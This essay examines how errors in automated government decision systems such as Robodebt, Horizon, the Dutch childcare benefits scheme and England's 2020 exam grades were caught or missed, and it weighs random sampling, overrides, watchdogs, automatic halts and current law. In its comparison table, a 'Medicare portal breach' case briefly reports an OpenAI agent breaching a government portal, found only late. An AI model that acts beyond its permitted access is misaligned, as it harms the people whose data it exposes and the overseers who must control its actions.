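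In the Dutch tax survey, people who trusted the tax authority more also felt a stronger duty to pay tax, with a correlation of 0.38 across all groups. But when private taxpayers gave the authority their lowest marks, in 2023, their sense of duty was 4.1 out of 5, the same as in 2021. The share who felt that tax was taken from them fell from 30 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2025. Dutch taxpayers seem to have separated their opinion of the authority from their duty to pay. But people who hide income are unlikely to admit it in the authority's own survey.

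The effect on complaints matters more for correcting errors, and it could go either way. To complain, a person has to doubt the decision and also believe that someone will listen. Suppose that 1,000 people receive wrong bills, and that these two beliefs are independent of each other. With invented percentages, the number who complain would be:

| Agency | Trust the bill | Think an appeal would work | Complaints |
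|---|---|---|---|
| Widely trusted | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| Partly trusted | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| Widely distrusted | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Widely distrusted, with a trusted appeal body | 10% | 60% | 540 |

In this example, complaints peak when half of the people trust the agency. The most trusted and most distrusted agencies receive the same number of complaints, so neither can judge its reputation by counting them. If people trust the appeal body more than the agency, complaints can keep rising as trust in the agency falls below half.

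The preliminary test by Wuttke and colleagues supports part of this reasoning. People who read that an AI's decisions were hard to contest became 0.90 points less confident that they could challenge an unfair decision by the state. The test did not measure whether they would then complain less. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 70 per cent of Australians who felt they had a say in what the government does trusted the federal government, compared with 18 per cent of those who felt they had none. This is consistent with distrust discouraging people from speaking up, but being ignored could equally have caused the distrust.

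Too much trust can also keep people from speaking up. Parviainen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people facing procedures they can't understand may make up for their lack of power by trusting the authorities without good reason. Such a person would pay a wrong bill without checking it.

Robodebt's refund records identify people whom the government wrongly charged, whether or not they complained, so researchers have an unusual chance to study how people respond to such errors. They could ask a sample of those people whether they disputed the debt and, if not, whether they believed the letter or thought objecting was pointless. Their memories may have changed since the scandal, so a study that began when an agency sent its letters would be more reliable.

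## What the cases share and which conditions kept correction working

The next table compares the six cases. The last column shows the time from the first documented warning, or the nearest equivalent, until someone stopped the harmful practice.

| Case | Reinforcing loop | Balancing loop | Who could stop the system | Time from warning to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Reliance on software weakened the skill needed to work without it | Tax authority's queries failed, because staff answered with the program's own text | The firm's managers | No warning on record; managers withdrew the program after seven years for other reasons |
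| Horizon | Convictions raised confidence in the software, which led to more accusations | Complaints and defence requests failed; a group lawsuit worked | The Post Office | About 13 years (first complaints to the end of its prosecutions in 2013) |
| Robodebt | Claimed debts looked like savings, which led to more letters | Legal advice, tribunal and Ombudsman failed; court cases worked | Ministers | 5 years (late 2014 to November 2019) |
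| Dutch childcare benefits | Fear of fraud led to strict rules, which made fraud look common | Objections and appeals failed; questions from parliament and journalists worked | Ministers and the highest administrative court | 10 years (2009 to 2019) |
| Flash Crash | Sales raised trading volume, which sped up the sales; falling prices drove buyers away | The exchange's automatic pause worked | The exchange | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale |
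| Medicare portal breach | None documented | Government monitoring failed; OpenAI's search of its own records worked late | OpenAI (the agent) and Services Australia (the portal) | 34 days from OpenAI's internal record to the agency's confirmation of the weakness |

In the three slowest cases, someone pointed out the fault years before anyone stopped it, but the warnings failed for different reasons. Horizon's faults stayed hidden from defendants and judges, so disclosure alone might have prevented many convictions. Government lawyers knew Robodebt's central fault before the first letter went out, so more evidence would have changed little unless it reached someone willing to refuse the scheme. In the Dutch case, officials and judges each took the other's position as support for their own.

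The Flash Crash ended quickly partly because everyone could see the price in real time and the exchange had decided in advance what would stop trading. A mistaken debt notice isn't public, so the person who receives it may not find out for years that thousands of others have received one too.

Hindsight can make the long delays look worse than they were, because a large department also receives many warnings about schemes that turn out to be sound. If lawyers object to 40 proposals and only two would have become disasters, a government that drops all 40 loses 38 useful schemes. But testing an objection sacrifices much less than dropping a scheme. In 2014, officials could have sought the senior legal opinion that ended Robodebt's averaging in 2019.

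Investigators examined these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases cannot show how often automation fails. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by Australia's information commissioner, counts 64 federal statutes that authorise automated decisions. Many of the systems operating under those statutes may have worked for years without serious harm. The failures suggest conditions that might have kept correction working. Confidential incident reporting in aviation and the reversal of England's exam grades in 2020 allow a partial test of those conditions, because correction worked in both.

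### Checks on a random sample

A fixed random sample keeps checks going even when staff find few errors. If the software learns from past cases, the sample can also protect what it learns.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides an automated decision into steps and classifies feedback loops by the step that the decision later affects. In one type, decisions determine which data the model learns from next. A lender discovers whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rates a group as bad risks, the lender refuses them and never sees the repayments that would show the mistake. The loop disappears if new cases enter the training data regardless of the decision. The Dutch benefits office could have broken it by checking a random sample of parents, whatever their risk scores, and retraining the model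 only on that sample.

This mathematical argument doesn't establish how much a sample would help a particular agency. Sampling is also harder for some institutions than for others. Checking a few hundred extra benefit claims takes staff time, but a lender would have to risk money on people it expects to default, and a court could hardly justify releasing defendants at random to improve a risk score.

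Random checks do not break every feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that often misunderstand non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so even a random sample of its users misses them. An agency that samples its current claimants will likewise miss people who have given up claiming. In the Dutch office's early risk model, unpaid repayment demands raised a parent's risk score, so families looked riskier when they could not afford to repay. A checker reading such a family's file would only confirm that the demand was unpaid.

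The result also depends on what checkers compare the decision with. If officials had checked a random sample of Robodebt debts for correct averaging, they would have found hardly any errors. They would have found the fault only by comparing the debts with payslips or asking whether the law allowed averaging.

### Override by the person handling the case

Override can correct errors because the person handling a case often knows things that the software doesn't. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that in the county where the trial ran, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and can investigate about 30 per cent.

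The trial covered 4,681 cases. In a randomly chosen part of them, the team could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. Children in these cases later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other cases, although teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could think about matters it left out, such as a recent change at home.

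Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it, because a trial without human decisions was neither legal nor practical. The trial took place in one county, as part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer. The result would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated the trial elsewhere.

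Overrides can also introduce errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Another study found that only some judges did better than the algorithm. In sentencing, a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and black defendants received longer sentences. The review suggests that prejudice may have caused some of these departures. An agency that allows overrides therefore needs to record each one and check later whether it improved the decision.

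### Green's critique of human oversight

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if the overseer cannot catch the errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggested that people often could not.

He argues that these policies can then make a flawed system seem legitimate. A government can adopt an unreliable program and defend it by pointing to the official who reviews each result. The public feels safer than it should. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the program.

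Green proposes that institutions, instead of individual reviewers, should provide most of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. Walter (2023) proposes, more narrowly, that institutions should rely on human overseers only where tests have shown that those overseers prevent harm.

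A later experiment supports Green's doubts about reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. Improving the program therefore reduced bias, which the reviewers did not do.

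One explanation is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A reviewer who turns down one woman may find the reasons sensible, and notice a problem only after comparing her with 50 similarly qualified men. The Post Office's helpline callers had the same difficulty because each could see only one branch. Reviewers may need regular figures for whole groups as well as individual files.

The workers in the child protection trial had a different job from the one Green criticises, so the trial contradicts him less than it seems to. They made the decision themselves, with their own information, and used the score as one more piece of evidence. A reviewer who has to approve a finished decision has much less information. The trial is good evidence that software can help people make decisions, but weak evidence that reviewers can catch the software's mistakes when it makes the decision.

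A stronger reply to Green is that existing human decisions can be poor too, and agencies rarely have to prove that those work. Grimon and Mills found that most California children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. If only software has to pass a test before use, an agency may keep a worse manual process for years. A fair test would compare the software and its reviewers with whatever the agency does now.

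The claim about legitimacy has less evidence than the claim about reviewers. The aged care algorithm is a good example, because an official formally signed each decision without being able to change the funding level, but it doesn't show that the signature reassured anybody. An experiment could test this by describing the same faulty program to two groups, mentioning a human reviewer to only one, and comparing how much each group trusts the program.

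Governments still rely on human reviewers. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that human review of AI output is becoming the default safeguard in American policy, in both the White House's national framework and new state laws.

### Turning one appeal into a repair for everyone

Software can repeat one mistake thousands of times, so correcting it only for people who appeal leaves most of the harm in place. If a faulty rule affects 10,000 people, and 2 per cent of them appeal and all win, the agency corrects 200 decisions and leaves 9,800 wrong. If the first successful appeal makes the agency examine the rule, it can correct all 10,000.

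Robodebt followed the first course for more than two years after a tribunal member ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Aged care could do the same. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the middle of 2026. If assessments continued at the earlier rate of about 200,000 a year, fewer than one person in 100 had requested a review. Each review concerns a lot of money for the person involved, since neighbouring funding levels differ by roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

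England's exam regulator, Ofqual, showed how fast a general repair can be. After the government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, schools submitted each pupil's expected grade for each subject and ranked the pupils in that subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's algorithm set most of the expected grades aside. It calculated a range of grades for each class from the school's results in earlier years and the pupils' previous exam results, then assigned those grades in rank order.

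If one pupil in 20 at a school usually got the top grade, the algorithm would give a class of 20 about one top grade, even if its teachers thought three pupils deserved it. For very small classes, the algorithm had too little data, so it used the teachers' grades instead. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes.

Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than schools had expected. Pupils protested, as they had in Scotland, where ministers had abandoned a similar adjustment on 11 August. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one.

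Several circumstances made it possible to correct the results in four days. Pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected, so nobody had to discover the fault alone. Universities were about to fill their places. Few people suspected the pupils of cheating. Above all, the schools' grades already existed, so Ofqual could use them in place of the algorithm's results.

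Individual appeals would have taken far longer. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them the same day. The correction was also slower than it looks, because it came more than a month after a parliamentary committee warned in July that the grading system could be unfair to some groups of pupils.

The correction also overshot because teachers' expectations were generous. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. The government had to let universities take more students, and grades did not return close to their 2019 level until 2023. Ministers may still have been right to accept this, because pupils who lost a university place in August could not wait for a more exact solution.

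Putting things right for everyone is harder when different faults have harmed different people. Horizon's faults affected different branches at different times, so the Post Office could not tell from one successful appeal which other shortfalls were false. Parliament eventually had to quash convictions as a group.

### A watchdog with its own data

The clearest evidence that independent data helps correction comes from comparing different checks on the same system. The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry into Robodebt relied on officials, one of whom misled it. Deanna Amato's court case led to a check of her real earnings, which exposed the false debt. The sub-postmasters likewise succeeded only after they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors.

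The Post Office could dismiss the accountants it had hired, so it matters who appoints a watchdog as well as what data it can read. A watchdog needs a legal right to take data directly from the system, a budget the agency cannot cut, and people who can interpret the data.

A watchdog needs the power to act as well as good data, but the Ombudsman could only recommend a change to the aged care rules. A watchdog's reports should also state which data it examined and which questions it left open, so that ministers cannot use a limited inquiry to defend a whole scheme, as they did with Robodebt.

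### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

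The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report to NASA what went wrong. Analysts may phone the reporter for details, then remove everything that could identify that person. They alert organisations that can fix the hazard and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the FAA learns of the incident another way, a pilot who reported an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify.

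The system has received about two million reports. That is strong evidence that people will admit mistakes to someone who cannot punish them. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because flying became much safer over the same decades partly through better radar, cockpit warnings and training. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

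Pilots have an unusually strong reason to report mistakes, since their own crew could be the next to make them. An official who reports a fault in a debt program gains much less and may annoy a minister. With Robodebt, lawyers had reported the fault to colleagues, who then left it out of the proposal to Cabinet, so a lack of reports was not the main problem. Protected reports would have to go to a body outside the department, which would have to publish them.

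Australia may try something similar for AI developers. The review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's announcement did not limit how officials could use the information in a report. If a regulator can use a report against the company that sent it, the company's lawyers will want to disclose as little as possible.

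### A named owner

Naming an owner lets people know where to send complaints and warnings, and reduces the problem of many hands. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) advises Australian organisations to list every program that informs a significant decision, and each program's accountable owner.

The evidence for this condition is the weakest, because none of the cases allows a comparison between a system with an owner and a similar one without. The exam grades suggest how ownership can go wrong, because the regulator took the blame for an algorithm designed to carry out the education secretary's instruction. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned eight days after the reversal, and the education department's most senior official lost his post. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years, but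 he stayed in office for another year.

An owner can answer for a system only if they have the power to stop it. The record should therefore name the person who has that power, and institutions should update the record when that person leaves. Otherwise an investigator may need years to establish who was responsible, as happened with Robodebt.

### Automatic halts

The five-second pause in Chicago needed no one's permission, so there was no delay while people argued about whether the problem was real. A welfare agency could commit itself to a similar automatic response.

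Suppose an agency checks 400 random debt demands a month, and about 4 per cent are normally wrong. It could announce that it will stop sending demands whenever checkers find 28 or more errors in a month. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 200. If the true error rate rose to 10 per cent, the agency would have about a 98 per cent chance of stopping in the first month. Because the rule was announced in advance, managers could not postpone the decision until after the next budget.

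A halt has to leave people in a safe position. Few people suffer if a debt demand arrives a month late, but stopping benefit payments could leave families without food. When a benefit system has a fault, the safe response might be to keep paying the previous amount. In aged care, it might be to let assessors choose the funding level until the department repairs the algorithm.

Thresholds can also change people's behaviour, as they may have done with traders in the magnet effect. Managers whose program has produced 26 errors might press the checkers to overlook the next two, so the checkers should report to someone else. The agency also needs to decide in advance who can restart the system. OpenAI kept that decision for itself when it paused training.

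### Manual capacity kept in practice

An institution can stop its software only if people can do the essential work without it. Ofqual could abandon its algorithm in four days because teachers had already graded every pupil. The accounting firm's staff had lost the skills to do the work themselves and needed about two years to recover them.

Staff capacity can run short as well as skill. In one week, Robodebt sent about as many letters as the number of cases officers had previously handled in a year. An agency that automates to handle more cases cannot return to manual work at the same volume, so it has to plan which cases it will postpone if the system fails.

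Staff must also use the capacity regularly. If they work a small random sample of cases by hand each month, as the accounting firm could have done, the results also provide the independent measure of errors that an automatic halt needs. Managers are more likely to keep paying for this if the law or an outside auditor requires it.

### What European and British law require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Of the conditions above, the article covers override and a halt that a person triggers.

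Even the draft Act required developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Walter's criticism that the Act ignores human error in the supervision of AI therefore goes too far. But Walter and Green both want someone to test whether overseers catch mistakes, and Article 14 does not expressly require this.

Companies and agencies do not yet have to comply with most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules are now postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI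 built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover a system like Horizon or Robodebt, because both only carried out rules written by people and the Act is not meant for such software. The Dutch risk model learned from data, so it would be more likely to qualify. An agency could therefore escape the oversight duty by replacing a learning model with a crude fixed rule, even if the rule treated people worse.

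In British law, the safeguards for automated decisions depend on how much a person takes part in the decision. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation, which has applied since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions that software makes alone using personal data. People affected have a right to be informed about the decision, give their side, have a person intervene, and contest the result.

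People do not have the rights in Article 22C if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if software strongly influenced the outcome. Post Office staff decided whom to prosecute, so Article 22C would probably not have helped the sub-postmasters. This exception also gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer improves anything. An official who signs a result without any power to change it might not count as meaningfully involved, but a claimant would have to find out that the official lacked this power before challenging the arrangement.

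Huq thinks an older rule can fill part of the gap. In a 1970s case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on software must therefore ask whether it is suitable and reliable, as well as check the facts of the case.

Courts apply this duty cautiously, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had made enough inquiries. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the test can adapt, because evidence of reliability becomes essential when an official depends on the software. If courts agreed with Huq, agencies would have a strong reason to measure their error rates. Until they do, a claimant would have to pay for a court case to test the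 argument.

### Australia's disclosure rules and planned framework

In October 2025, the OAIC searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything. Some may never have used their authority, and the OAIC did not ask them. It found outside evidence of automation at two of the agencies that had not disclosed any. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that said it did not use AI without human oversight, while a program calculated fees in its online portal. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. The OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every type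 of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning.

Disclosure also has limited value if no one can act on it. IDM lists the health department, which runs the aged care algorithm, as one of the four agencies that disclosed their use. That disclosure did not give assessors the power to correct a result.

From 10 December 2026, a wider duty will require federal agencies and most larger companies to explain in their privacy policies which significant decisions software makes or substantially informs. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) points out that the duty can cover a score or recommendation that a person considers before deciding. It therefore covers assisted decisions that Article 22C leaves out. But it doesn't give people a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

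OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australian federal legislation, adds the condition that a system which makes administrative decisions needs express authority in law. This would not have prevented Robodebt, because the scheme lacked a lawful basis for averaging, not for automation. According to the OAIC, social security law had allowed officials to use computer programs for decisions since 2001.

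The government plans a general framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023. It consulted the public in 2024 and early 2025, and iTnews reports that it has put the attorney-general in charge of the work. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)).

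Automation is spreading under separate laws. When iTnews reported on the bill to restore human override in aged care, the Senate had passed it but the lower house had not. Another bill would let computers make decisions that call for discretion or judgement in the national disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote in a post quoted by iTnews that this bill would make automated decisions harder to review.
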